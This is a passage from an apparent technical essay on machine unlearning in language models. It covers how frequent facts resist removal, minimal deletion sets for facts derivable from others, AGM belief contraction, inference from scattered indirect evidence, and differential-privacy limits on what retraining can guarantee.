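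Facts that appear often in the training data are especially hard to unlearn. In *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025) trained small models on 10,000 invented biographies, repeating about a sixth of them ten times as often as the rest. They then used questions and answers to unlearn facts from both the frequent and the infrequent biographies. In the smallest model, accuracy on questions about people's employers fell below 20 per cent for both. But when the researchers gave the model the start of a biography to continue, it named the correct employer about 20 percentage points more often for people from the frequent biographies.

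They found the same tendency for real facts in OLMo-7B, whose training data is public. For capitals, authors of books and a mix of Wikipedia facts, they counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as France and Paris, appeared near each other. The frequent facts they chose appeared at least 100 times as often as the rare ones and were consistently harder to remove. In some cases the model stopped answering questions with a frequent fact but could still judge whether the fact was true almost as well as before.

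### What a detector misses

The alternative is to find the documents and retrain without them. Suppose that 20,000 documents in the training data give the year the bridge opened, and a detector finds 99 per cent of them. That would be excellent for a content-based search, but 200 documents would remain. In general, a detector that finds a share r of the N documents stating a fact leaves N(1 − r) behind. Running the same detector again would not help, because it would miss the same 200.

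Whether 200 documents are enough to teach a model the year depends on how many times it has to see a fact to learn it. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that how often a fact appears in the training data strongly predicts whether a model can recall it. The survey *Language Model Behavior* (2023) cites earlier evidence that removing the relevant documents before training makes a model less accurate on a fact. Neither finding shows how many documents can safely remain.

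Gaber, Dolev and colleagues (2026), in *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge*, measured this more directly with 2,048 invented facts, such as that a company called Cultramive sells silver-plated bicycles. They controlled how many times documents paraphrasing each fact appeared in the training data, then tested the models on multiple-choice questions kept out of training. With no documents, accuracy was about chance. It then rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so early exposures added more than later ones. If learning about the bridge followed a similar curve, the 200 remaining documents would teach the model much more than their 1 per cent share of the original 20,000 suggests.

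In another of their ten experiments, Bordt and Pawelczyk needed many more documents to teach a model new facts. They trained it on thousands of paraphrases of each of four invented texts, including an account of a Martian government. They tested the model every 1,000 training steps and added more paraphrases if it was behind schedule and fewer if it was ahead. This took 26 million tokens, or about 6.5 million for each text, which would be 13,000 documents per text if a paraphrase averaged 500 tokens. Even then, the model answered only 25 per cent of the questions correctly, so by this estimate 200 documents would hardly matter.

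The two experiments tested different things. Choosing the right answer from a list is easier than producing it, and one fact about a company is less to learn than a text with several specific details. Bordt and Pawelczyk warn that their machine-written paraphrases may be less informative than natural documents, and that their estimate is rough because the number of paraphrases varies.

The size of the training set also matters. In the Hubble experiments, Wei and colleagues inserted the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, and the models trained on the smaller set memorised them better. Models also tended to forget texts that appeared early in training and never again. A model would therefore probably learn less from the same 200 documents if they were mixed into the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3 than it would in a small experiment. Larger models,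 however, memorise more. In the experiment by Liu and colleagues, the smallest model could recite 76,648 sequences, while the largest could recite 175,813 from the same data.

*From Data to Knowledge* (2025) argues that there may be no clear point at which a model learns a fact, and instead measures how well models recall facts as a function of how often they have encountered them. A developer would then have to decide how much recall is acceptable before knowing how many documents can remain. The best-known facts would need the most thorough searches. If 20 documents could remain, the detector would have to find 99.9 per cent of the 20,000 documents about the bridge, but only 60 per cent of those about a private person mentioned in 50 documents.

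Documents in other languages complicate the count. Gaber and colleagues trained models on English and Arabic together and measured how much an exposure in one language improved answers in the other. In their smaller model, with 360 million parameters, an exposure in the other language helped only 0.9 per cent as much as one in the language of the question. By that measure, a thousand Arabic documents about the bridge would help the model answer in English about as much as nine English ones. In a model with 7 billion parameters, the figure was 5.9 per cent, equivalent to 59 English documents. Missing an Arabic document therefore matters less for English answers than missing an English one, at least in models of these sizes. But the model can still learn to give the year in Arabic from the Arabic documents, so a request to forget the year altogether needs a search in every language.

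### Searching by meaning

One could blame these problems on crude search tools and expect better ones to solve them. Software can already turn passages into lists of numbers, with similar lists for passages with similar meanings, and retrieve everything close to a given sentence. Such a search could find "Drivers first crossed the river here in 1932", which an n-gram rule would miss. Liu and colleagues call for similarity measures that go beyond n-grams and for treating groups of similar texts as a single unit of data.

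A better detector that found 99.99 per cent of the documents about the bridge would leave only two. Developers who filter pretraining data with classifiers already rely on this kind of improvement. But the detector must also avoid deleting too much. In a collection of a billion documents, wrongly flagging 0.1 per cent of the unrelated pages would delete a million of them, fifty times the 20,000 that state the year.

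Even a perfect measure of similarity would not settle which documents to delete. A search by meaning gives each document a score, and someone has to choose the score above which documents are deleted. A page that states the year the bridge opened in different words would score near the top. Lower scores might go to a page that dates the opening to "the early thirties", a photograph of the finished bridge captioned "summer 1933", and a report of its fiftieth anniversary in 1982, from which a reader could work out the year. All of these contain information about when the bridge opened, and the request to forget the year does not specify which of them to delete.

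If the developer lowered the threshold until a retrained model could no longer give the year, the result would still depend on the developer's choice of how to ask the question and how many correct guesses count as knowledge. A model that can't produce the year unaided might still pick it from a list of four, and the developer would have to delete more documents to prevent that.

The choice of matching rule matters even when the starting list is fixed. Liu and colleagues applied four matching rules to one list of sequences and got four different retrained models, each trained from scratch on exactly the data its rule kept.

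## Deleted facts that follow from the facts that remain

If a developer deleted every sentence that states the year the bridge opened, a reader could still work it out from the report on its fiftieth anniversary. Wu, Yadav and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Deep Unlearning in Large Language Models*, study this problem for facts that follow from one another by explicit rules. In their example, a model must forget that Camila Flores's child is Wyatt Ross. The model retains the facts that Xavier Ross is Camila's husband and Wyatt's father. Anyone who gets these two facts from the model can conclude that Wyatt is Camila's child.

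The conclusion could be wrong in real life, because Wyatt might be Xavier's son from an earlier marriage. Wu and colleagues treat the inference as a rule without exceptions, so they can calculate what a developer has to delete along with a fact.

### Deductive closure and minimal deletion sets

They write each fact as a triple, such as (Camila Flores, child, Wyatt Ross). Let K be the set of facts that the model knows before unlearning, and let R be a set of rules. The rule in the example is

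(X, husband, Z) ∧ (Y, father, Z) → (X, child, Y)

where ∧ means "and", and X, Y and Z can be any people. The deductive closure of K under R, written Ω(K, R), is the smallest set that contains K and to which the rules can add nothing new. One way to build it is to apply every rule to K, add the conclusions, and repeat until no new facts appear.

Now let k be the target fact and U the set of facts that an unlearning method removes. The method deeply unlearns k if

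k ∉ Ω(K∖U, R)

so that nobody can derive k from the remaining facts by the rules. Wu and colleagues call unlearning superficial if it removes k itself but leaves k derivable.

A method could achieve deep unlearning by removing everything the model knows. To rule this out, Wu and colleagues define a minimal deep unlearning set, or minimal deletion set for short. It is a set U* for which k ∉ Ω(K∖U*, R), while k ∈ Ω(K∖U, R) for every proper subset U of U*. Removing U* therefore prevents k from being deduced, and keeping any fact in U* would make k deducible again.

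If the target can be derived only by combining the facts about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father, there are two minimal deletion sets, each containing the target and one of those facts. The choice of set determines which of the two facts remains for the retrained model to learn. In the bridge example, by contrast, it made little difference which ten documents stayed in the training data, because they all contained the same year.

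If the full concept set contains only the documents that state the target, the target can still be derived from the documents that remain after the set is removed. If the set also contains enough other documents to block the derivation, there are two possible sets, and a request to forget Camila's child gives no reason to prefer either.

### How the algorithm finds the sets

Wu and colleagues find minimal deletion sets with a randomised algorithm. It starts by marking the target for removal and listing every way to derive it in one step. For each derivation that has no marked premise yet, it marks one premise at random. For instance, if the rules derive "Camila's husband is Xavier" from "Xavier's wife is Camila", removing the first fact means removing the second as well. The algorithm repeats these steps for each newly marked fact, since the rules could otherwise restore it, and stops when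 it has processed every marked fact.

By then, the algorithm may have marked more facts than necessary. Suppose the target follows from Camila's marriage combined with "Wyatt's father is Xavier", and also from her marriage combined with "Xavier's child is Wyatt". The algorithm might mark the father for the first derivation and the marriage for the second, although removing the marriage alone would have blocked both. A second stage goes through the marked facts in random order and restores any that don't make the target derivable again. The facts still marked at the end form a minimal deletion set.

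Different random choices can lead to different sets, so Wu and colleagues run the algorithm many times. In the example with two derivations, it could return the target and the marriage, or the target and both facts linking Xavier to Wyatt. The first set has two facts and the second has three, but both are minimal, because restoring any fact in either set would make the target deducible again.

### Forgetting one fact about an invented family

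To test unlearning methods, Wu and colleagues built the benchmark EDU-RELAT. It describes 100 fictitious people over four generations, with 400 facts about family relationships and 300 about birth years, birthplaces and jobs. Forty-eight rules connect the family facts. The researchers first considered real knowledge bases but found them too incomplete. Some listed one country as the neighbour of another without listing the reverse.

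For more than half of the facts, the algorithm found 6 to 17 minimal deletion sets. There may be more, since a random search can miss some.

The count also depends on the rules. Wu and colleagues give ten rules for deriving that one person is another's child. Two of these, as printed, would make a son-in-law or daughter-in-law a child. They were probably meant to be about a parent's spouse. Correcting a rule can change which facts someone can derive, and so which sets are minimal. Anyone defining a full concept set this way would have to settle the rules before looking for the data.

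Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT2-XL, Phi-1.5, Llama 2 and Llama 3, which have between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters, on the invented facts. They then tried to make each model forget 55 family facts, one at a time, using gradient ascent and three other methods. Like gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation makes the target answer less likely, but it also discourages the model from moving too far from the original. The task-vector method overtrains a copy of the model on the target and subtracts the resulting parameter change from the original. Who's Harry Potter also overtrains a copy, but uses it to lower the probability of words that the copy favours more than the original does.

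Two measures describe the results. Recall is the share of a minimal deletion set that the method has removed, calculated for whichever set it comes closest to completing:

recall = max over U* of |U ∩ U*| / |U*|

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. A perfect result has a recall and an accuracy of 1. If recall is below 1, someone can still derive the target, unless the random search missed a set that the method had removed completely.

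No method reached even 0.8 on both measures. Gradient ascent on Llama 2 came closest. When accuracy was at least 0.8, its average recall was 0.75. When recall was at least 0.8, its average accuracy was 0.77, so the model lost roughly 160 unrelated facts to forget one. On Llama 3, the corresponding figures were 0.73 and 0.72. Who's Harry Potter did far worse, with an accuracy of 0.07 on Llama 2 and 0.19 on Llama 3 when recall was at least 0.8.

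Gradient ascent could remove the target fact alone with little damage. Deep unlearning was harder because removing a single fact could require removing more than ten supporting facts as well. The damage was mainly to similar facts. On the Llama models, gradient ascent preserved more than 80 per cent of the biographical facts but only about 60 per cent of the family facts.

### How the choices multiply

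The number of minimal deletion sets grows quickly when a fact has several unrelated derivations. Suppose that m derivations each use two premises, that no two derivations share a premise, and that nobody can derive any of the premises from other facts. Every minimal deletion set then contains the target and exactly one premise from each derivation. There are two ways to block each derivation, so the number of sets is

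2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2^m

One derivation gives two possible sets of facts to delete, five give 32, and twenty give more than a million. Each set leaves different facts in the data, so the 32 sets lead to 32 retain sets and 32 candidate retrained models. Choosing the smallest set would not narrow the choice, because each of the 32 contains six facts.

Shared premises reduce the number of minimal sets. When both derivations in the earlier example used Camila's marriage, there were two minimal sets instead of four, and one was smaller. A developer could reasonably choose the smaller one, but this would add a policy about what to preserve that the original request did not state.

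These sets also contain facts, while retraining requires a set of documents. After choosing to delete Camila's marriage, the developer would still have to find every document that mentions it. A family-history page might give both the marriage and Wyatt's father. Dropping the page would remove evidence for both, so the developer would have to edit it to remove only the marriage.

### An older theory of giving up beliefs

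Philosophers and computer scientists have long studied how to give up a belief that follows from others. The dominant theory is AGM, named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006), Alchourrón and Makinson had earlier worked on changes in legal codes. Wu and colleagues do not mention AGM, so the comparison that follows is an interpretation of their work, not a result from them or the belief-revision literature.

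AGM represents a person's beliefs by a set K that contains all of its own logical consequences. Contraction removes a belief p from K to produce a new set, K ÷ p. Bonanno (2023), in *Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals*, gives the example of a prosecutor who believes a defendant is guilty because he confessed. If she discovers that someone extorted the confession, she may stop believing he is guilty without starting to believe he is innocent.

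Six basic postulates restrict what contraction can do:

- Closure: the new set contains everything that follows from it.
- Success: the new set does not contain p, unless p is a logical truth.
- Inclusion: contraction adds no beliefs.
- Vacuity: if p was not in K, nothing changes.
- Extensionality: removing either of two logically equivalent beliefs has the same result.
- Recovery: adding p back restores every belief that K contained, or K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

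Two further postulates concern giving up "p and q". Any belief that survives giving up p and survives giving up q must survive giving up "p and q". If giving up "p and q" removes p, every belief that survives giving up "p and q" must also survive giving up p alone.

Together, closure and success rule out superficial unlearning. If the rule about husbands and fathers is part of the logic, a set that contains the facts about Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father must also contain the target. But the postulates do not determine which premise to give up. A contraction may remove the fact about the marriage, the fact about the father, or both. If the rule is itself a belief, a contraction could remove the rule instead.

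The standard construction starts with the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, called remainders. A selection function chooses one or more of them, and the contraction keeps only what they have in common. Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson proved that this method produces exactly the contractions that satisfy the six basic postulates. Someone still has to choose the selection function, because logic determines only the remainders.

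Gärdenfors proposed making the selection by epistemic entrenchment, an ordering of beliefs by how useful they are for inquiry and decisions. A law of nature would normally be more entrenched than a single observation, for example. Write p < q if q is more entrenched than p. A belief q in K then survives the removal of p exactly when

p < (p ∨ q)

where ∨ means "or". Roughly, q has support that does not depend on p. If the target rests only on Camila's marriage and Wyatt's father, contraction gives up whichever is less entrenched, and if they are equally entrenched it gives up both. Once someone has fixed the ordering, there is only one result.

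*From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) states that the theory requires this preference ordering but gives limited guidance on how to obtain it. In the family example, Camila might care most about hiding her marriage, while Wyatt might want the model to forget his father. The developer might prefer to delete whichever fact appears in fewer documents. Each preference could produce a different retrained model.

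A later version of the theory is even closer to Wu and colleagues' definitions. It works on a belief base, a list of explicitly held beliefs that need not include everything that follows from them. A p-kernel is a set of these beliefs that implies p but would not if any one were removed. An incision function removes at least one member of every kernel. In the example with five separate derivations, the two premises of each derivation form a kernel, and the target is a kernel by itself. The smallest incisions are therefore the same 32 minimal deletion sets.

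Belief bases also avoid the recovery postulate, which would be a poor requirement for deletion. Suppose an AGM contraction removes the target and Camila's marriage. To satisfy recovery, it must keep the conditional belief "if Camila's child is Wyatt, her husband is Xavier". Anyone who later supplied the target would then recover the marriage too. The postulate is controversial even when applied to people's beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a reader who learns from a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, then discovers that the book is a novel. If a reliable source later confirms that Cleopatra had a child, the reader has no reason to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter.

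The analogy has limits because AGM describes an ideal reasoner with definite beliefs. *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024) treats as open the question of when language models resemble rational agents and when they are more like databases or simulators of agents. Whatever the answer, the choice between premises arises for any store of facts from which someone can draw conclusions.

### Real facts with many supports

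Wu and colleagues worked with invented people and fixed rules. Two of them later worked with Wei, Niu and colleagues on *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2025), which tested real facts with less certain connections. The facts came from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts based largely on Wikipedia. For each of two models, a Llama with 8 billion parameters and a Qwen with 7 billion, the team selected 200 facts that the model knew and tried to remove them.

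After unlearning, they asked the model about related facts and collected those it still held with enough confidence, following chains of up to three facts from the target. A separate language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, then rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the target. The effectiveness score was the average proportional fall in this rating, where 1 meant the support had disappeared. For comparison, they also calculated the score from the target fact alone.

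Counting related facts lowered measured effectiveness by at least 20 per cent in most of the 40 combinations of model, unlearning method and training format tested, and by over 30 per cent in more than half. With negative preference optimisation on Qwen, for instance, one score dropped from 0.389 to 0.244. Some of the largest percentage drops mean little because the method had barely removed the target. One drop of 74 per cent, for example, was from 0.027 to 0.007.

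The methods that scored well often did so by damaging knowledge that should have been unaffected. One scored 0.904 on Llama even with related facts included, but the model then gave its original answer to only 17.5 per cent of questions about neighbouring facts.

The evidence for a target was also sometimes weak. In one case, a model no longer had high confidence that B+H Architects had created Brookfield Place in Toronto. It retained the facts that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge inferred the missing fact from these two, but no strict rule derives it from them. The inference relies partly on what such facts usually suggest, so no list of rules would identify everything to delete.

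Several of the same researchers have since tried to remove the supporting facts deliberately. *Making LLMs Truly Forget* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, September 2026) introduces a method called DUMIC, which treats a derivation as a path between two people or things. Camila is married to Xavier, and Xavier is Wyatt's father, so removing either connection breaks the path from Camila to Wyatt.

DUMIC first searches for such paths by asking the model about related people and things. It also searches the model's internal calculations for names that do not appear in its answers. Another language model then discards paths that do not support the target. Finally, DUMIC calculates a minimum cut, the set of connections with the lowest total weight that breaks every remaining path. Each fact is weighted by the model's confidence in it, so the method tends to delete facts with lower confidence.

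Wang and colleagues tested it on facts about Harry Potter, using Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B. For each model they chose the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths. A search of a reference graph built from the novels found an average of about 28 paths per target for Gemma and 32 for Qwen. Many of these paths probably share facts, so the number of minimal deletion sets should be far below 2^28, but it would be surprising if there were only one.

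With gradient ascent on Gemma, the three options compared as follows. The forgetting score measures how far unlearning weakened the supporting paths.

| Facts removed | Forgetting score | Answers unchanged on nearby facts | Reasoning score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100% | 0.814 |
| Targets only | 0.552 | 88.8% | 0.740 |
| Targets and all supporting facts found | 1.000 | 0% | 0 |
| Targets and minimum cut | 0.690 | 90.5% | 0.698 |

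The model with the perfect forgetting score no longer works; it scored perfectly because the measure also counts wrong answers as forgetting. In AGM terms, removing every supporting fact resembles a contraction that keeps only what all the remainders share. This avoids choosing between premises but loses far more than necessary. The minimum cut preserved most of the nearby knowledge, but left many supporting paths intact. On Qwen, it raised the forgetting score from 0.799 to 0.926, while the share of unchanged answers on nearby facts fell from 88.5 to 74.5 per cent.

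DUMIC must also find the paths before it can cut them. It found valid paths for 93 per cent of the targets on Gemma and 96 per cent on Qwen, but fewer paths in total than the search of the reference graph found. On Qwen, its average forgetting score across five unlearning methods fell from 0.99 with 50 targets to 0.73 with 200. Wang and colleagues suggest it may have missed more of the paths for the additional targets.

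The confidence weights do the same job as an entrenchment ordering, since they select one deletion set from many. They are a sensible way to limit damage to a model, but a weak basis for defining what it should have forgotten. A model's confidence in Camila's marriage does not measure how private the marriage is or how much losing that fact would matter to anyone. Two models trained on the same documents could have different confidence in the same facts, and DUMIC could then choose different cuts for the same request. The definition of the retain set would then depend on the model the developer was trying to correct.

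### Inferences that the model does not draw

Deductive closure may seem too demanding a standard, because a model can know two facts without combining them. Wei and colleagues cite earlier studies of knowledge editing in which changing one fact in a model often failed to change the conclusions that depend on it. Even o4-mini, their judge, sometimes missed steps that human raters noticed in longer chains of inference. If a retrained model would never connect Camila with Wyatt, perhaps its developer can leave both premises in the data.

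All three studies show that someone could reconstruct a deleted fact from the facts a model retains, but they don't show that the model would do so unprompted. Wu and colleagues checked which facts the model retained and applied the rules themselves. Wei and colleagues gave the inference to a separate judge, and Wang and colleagues measured the model's confidence in the facts along each path.

For a privacy request, an outsider's ability to make the inference may be enough to cause harm. If Camila wants nobody to learn about her child from the model, it does not help her that a user has to combine two answers to do so. The philosopher Isaac Levi drew a similar distinction for people. On his account, an AGM belief set contains what someone is committed to believing, which usually goes well beyond what they actually believe. Deductive closure likewise describes what follows from a model's facts,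 whether or not the model has inferred it.

Suppose instead that the request is only that the model not name Wyatt when asked about Camila's children. The developer could then ignore inferences that the model can't make. But the set of documents to delete would now depend on how well the retrained model reasons. The developer might need to delete only the direct statements for a small model that answers immediately, but also a premise for a larger one that works through the question. The developer could not fix the retain set before training, because they would have to train and test the model to find out which inferences it makes.

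This problem is more pressing for models that write out their reasoning before answering, because they can write down one fact and then use it in the next step. *REDaCT* (Maccoby and Wang, 2026) describes how unlearning fails in such models. In a version of the TOFU benchmark with written reasoning, a model can give an evasive final answer after its reasoning has revealed the facts it was supposed to forget. One model was meant to forget the fictional author Kalkidan Abera, but its reasoning described her as an Ethiopian health writer and named one of her books. A stronger method, R²MU, suppressed such leaks but left the model unable to reason coherently on 95 to 100 per cent of questions about the forgotten authors.

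These failures show that checking only the final answer can miss information that a user can read in the reasoning. They are failures to remove stored facts, so they don't measure how often reasoning models derive a deleted fact from others.

Maccoby and Wang's own method leaves the parameters unchanged. A detector checks the reasoning one sentence at a time, cuts it off at the first sentence that reveals forgotten information, and steers the model towards a refusal. This worked almost perfectly on the invented authors, whose facts the detector had learned to recognise. It might work less well for Camila. A detector trained only on the fact that Wyatt is her child might not stop a sentence about her husband or a later one about Wyatt's father, and those two sentences would give the user both premises.

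## Knowledge inferred from data that never state it

The fact about Camila's child follows from two other facts, so deleting either one prevents the inference. Models also learn from weak evidence spread over thousands of examples, and they can still make the inference if any one example is deleted. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues demonstrated this early on in *Connecting the Dots* (2024). They wanted to know whether a model could still learn a dangerous fact if a developer removed every statement of it but left hints in documents such as descriptions of standard laboratory protocols.

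### Naming a city from its distances

For a harmless version of the problem, the researchers gave five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) meaningless labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 25,000 short examples, each giving the distance or compass direction between a labelled city and a known one. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. The known cities were all at least 2,000 km away, so the model could not just name a close neighbour. They also added noise to the distances so that they would not exactly match figures the model might have memorised.

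A person with a globe could find the city from three distances. The distance from Sydney places it on a circle, a second distance usually narrows this to two points, and a third picks one of them. The model saw the examples separately during training and was not shown them again when questioned, but it still named the right city 56 per cent of the time on average. It could also use the answer to choose the local food from a list that included foods of neighbouring countries, giving the correct one a probability of 57 per cent.

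A model might often answer "Paris" whatever the label, so Treutlein and colleagues also measured how often it gave each answer when asked about the other labels. The fine-tuned models consistently beat this baseline. GPT-3.5 essentially failed when given up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being trained on them. This suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the cities during training rather than when asked.

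Four other tasks had the same structure:

| What the training examples show | What no example states | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Single flips of a coin | Whether it lands heads 70 or 80 per cent of the time | The models' answers told the two coins apart in 22 of 24 cases for GPT-3.5 and 8 of 8 for GPT-4 |
| Inputs and outputs of 19 functions | The definition of each function, such as x + 14 | GPT-3.5 could define most of the simple functions but struggled with more complex ones |
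| Outputs from an unnamed pair of functions | Which two functions are in use | Better than the baseline, but poor |
| Whether sums of hidden zeros and ones are odd or even | The hidden values | GPT-3.5 gave the correct values an average probability of 80 per cent |

In the city experiment, no training example says that City 50337 is Paris. If the full concept set contains only examples that say so, it is empty. Removing it leaves D unchanged, so the retrained reference is A(D), the original model. A developer could then meet the definition by doing nothing, while the model continued to name Paris more than half the time.

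The developer could instead count every distance from City 50337 as part of the concept. That works here because a label marks all 5,045 relevant examples. The task with the unnamed pair of functions had no label to search for, and ordinary text rarely has one.

The coins also differ from Camila's family in that no single flip is a premise whose removal breaks the inference. Telling a 70 per cent coin from an 80 per cent coin with 90 per cent confidence takes at least 122 flips, but deleting flips until 121 remained would make the estimate only slightly less certain. There is therefore no minimal deletion set until someone decides how much confidence counts as knowing.

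These inferences were unreliable, varying between training runs and with the wording of the questions. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to make the much more complex inferences that dangerous knowledge would require. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks tried with both, though the two models may have differed in more than size. Both are now old, so their failures are weak evidence about current models. The datasets are a more lasting limitation, because the researchers built each one around a single hidden pattern, whereas real hints would be scattered among irrelevant documents. That could make the inference harder, although the variety of real data might help.

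### Retraining on ordinary text without the direct evidence

In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied what models infer about grammar from ordinary text by retraining them from scratch. "Most adults who left Victoria noticed themselves" is correct English, but the same sentence with "herself" is not. A model that prefers the correct version has learned to connect the pronoun with "adults" instead of the nearer name.

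Direct evidence for a grammatical rule consists of sentences that contain the construction it governs. In 2024, Patil and colleagues removed the direct evidence for one rule at a time and retrained the models. Accuracy generally fell only modestly, so other sentences must have taught the models much of the rule, but nobody had identified which ones.

To find them, Dai and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate what deleting a training example would do without actually retraining. Let f measure some behaviour of the model, and let q describe how f changes as the parameters change. Let gᵢ describe how the model's error on training sentence i changes with the parameters. For N training sentences, deleting sentence i changes f by approximately

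(1/N) · qᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

where H describes how the average training error curves around the final parameters. The estimate is large when learning the sentence moves the parameters in a direction that matters for the behaviour. The formula is only an approximation, and for neural networks it measures something slightly different, namely how the behaviour responds when a sentence counts for more in training. The researchers therefore tested the sentences it picked out by retraining without them.

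They trained five small models on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia and ranked every sentence by a normalised version of this score for each of 15 grammatical rules. After setting aside the direct evidence, they removed the 60,000 highest-ranked sentences, about 2.5 per cent of the data, and trained again. For every rule and every model, accuracy fell more than it did when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3.2 to 44.4 percentage points, with a median of about 12. Some of the largest losses were on rules that the original models had barely learned.

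For the five rules with enough direct evidence to compare, removing 60,000 indirect sentences did more damage than removing 60,000 direct ones. This comparison favours the indirect evidence, because the researchers selected the indirect sentences for their influence but drew the direct ones at random, and many direct sentences stayed in the data. Even so, a developer who tried to make a model forget one of these rules by deleting only the sentences that contain it would leave behind much of the evidence that teaches it.

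Defining the full concept set as all the sentences that influence the behaviour enough requires a cut-off, because influence is a matter of degree. The researchers chose 60,000 and also tried 20,000. The ranking also depends on the trained model, and each of the five models had its own. The sentences also matter to more than one rule. Removing those for one rule lowered accuracy on other rules by an average of 2.2 points in the same grammatical category and 0.4 points in different categories.

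Indirect evidence is not always enough. Dai and colleagues cite several studies in which models generalised weakly or failed to learn a construction. Other research shows that a document can affect what a model learns about a fact without containing evidence for it. According to *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025), models learn claims more readily from sources that the rest of the training data confirms. A page that never mentions the bridge could therefore make a model more likely to learn the date another page gives for it, by confirming something else on that other page.

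### A diagnosis predicted from other people's records

The same kind of inference can reveal sensitive information about a person whose records are no longer in the data. Bogen and colleagues describe someone, p₀, whose records a developer deletes before retraining from scratch. The data still include records of other people, p₁ to pₙ, who resemble p₀ by some measure. A user then gives the model some facts about p₀, such as an address and demographic details, and asks about p₀'s health. The model combines these facts with what it learned from the others and correctly predicts a sensitive diagnosis.

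Suppose 1,000 people in the training set, including p₀, share the same age group, occupation and district, and 700 of them, also including p₀, have a certain lung disease. A model that has learned this pattern gives p₀ a 70 per cent chance of having the disease. A model retrained without p₀'s record gives 699 out of 999, or 69.97 per cent. Retraining removes everything p₀'s record contributed, but anyone who knows p₀'s age group, occupation and district can still learn practically the same thing from the model.

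Deleting the data of similar people as well would help p₀, but they have not asked for deletion. It is also unclear how similar to p₀ someone would have to be to be included. People in the next district or a related occupation provide weaker evidence about p₀, and a developer who kept widening the group would end up with a model that could not predict the disease for anybody.

Whether p₀ has grounds for complaint depends on why p₀ asked for deletion. Bogen and colleagues note that if p₀ objected to the use of personal data without consent, inferences from other people's data may be acceptable, provided those people consented. California's privacy regulators take a broader view, treating an inferred characteristic as personal information when a company uses it to build a profile of someone.

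A company that has stored its guess about p₀'s health has created a new record, which it can delete. If the guess isn't stored but the model can make it when given the right details, there is no such record. Bogen and colleagues suggest that blocking the answer may suit that situation better than removing data.

### Why a useful database must teach something

Statisticians faced this problem long before anyone tried to delete data from a language model. In 1977, Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a database that publishes statistics about people should reveal nothing about a person that one could not learn without it. Dwork proved in *Differential Privacy* (2006) that a formal version of this goal cannot be achieved. Dwork and Naor developed the argument in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases* and traced the difficulty to the outside knowledge that a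 user may bring to any useful database.

In the usual example, a medical study establishes that smoking causes lung cancer. An insurer who knows that Alice smokes now considers her more likely to develop cancer and raises her premium. The insurer needed both facts, since the study alone reveals nothing specific about Alice, and her smoking did not suggest cancer until the study established the link. By Dalenius's standard, the study has violated her privacy, whether or not she took part. The only way to prevent this would be to withhold the finding that the study was done to produce.

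Dwork's own example is more artificial but closer to the proof. In it, a person's exact height is a secret, and a database gives the average heights of women of different nationalities. A user knows that the radio presenter Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. That fact alone reveals little about her height, but the user can look up the average in the database and subtract two inches to get her exact height.

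The general argument constructs such a piece of outside knowledge for any useful database. Let w be something that users learn from the database and could not have predicted, and let y be a private fact about a person. For simplicity, code each as a whole number from 0 to 99. Now let a third party publish

z = (y + w) mod 100

which means the remainder after dividing y + w by 100. If y is 42 and w is 77, then z is 19. Someone who sees only z learns nothing, because every value of w was equally likely, and so every value of y still fits. But someone with access to the database knows that w is 77 and can calculate (19 − 77) mod 100 = 42.

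The full proof also covers answers that are only partly unpredictable, by extracting from them a key that looks almost random. The result still holds when noise is added to the answers, as long as users still learn something from them. A person's secret can leak even if they are not in the database, because the proof uses only the database's answer and the third party's clue.

This shows that no useful database can guarantee Dalenius's goal against every possible piece of outside knowledge. It does not show that every secret is at risk. Nobody is likely to publish z, and a developer might still be able to hide a specific fact from people with particular information. But someone can make the inference in the smoking example, or infer p₀'s diagnosis, without a contrived clue like z.

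Dwork proposed differential privacy as a more modest standard, which limits the extra risk a person takes on by being in the database. If the study would have reached the same conclusion without Alice, taking part did her almost no additional harm, even if the conclusion itself harms her. The guarantee therefore does not limit what others can infer about her without using her data.

Like differential privacy, the retrained reference leaves general findings in place. It compares training on D with training on D∖S, and (ε, δ)-unlearning takes its inequalities from differential privacy. If a retrained model predicts p₀'s diagnosis from other people's records, the retraining has still worked, because it was only supposed to undo the use of p₀'s own records.

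A request that the model reveal nothing about p₀'s health is much closer to Dalenius's goal. A request to forget Spiderman is roughly as close if it means that a user should not be able to learn anything about him from the model. The theorem concerns people in statistical databases and does not apply directly to fictional characters, but a developer would still have to specify what the user already knows before anyone could determine what the model must not add.

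### When one person's record affects the others

Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2011) argued in *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy* that no method can be both private and useful without some assumption about how the data were generated. In their view, differential privacy protects participation best when people's records are independent of one another.

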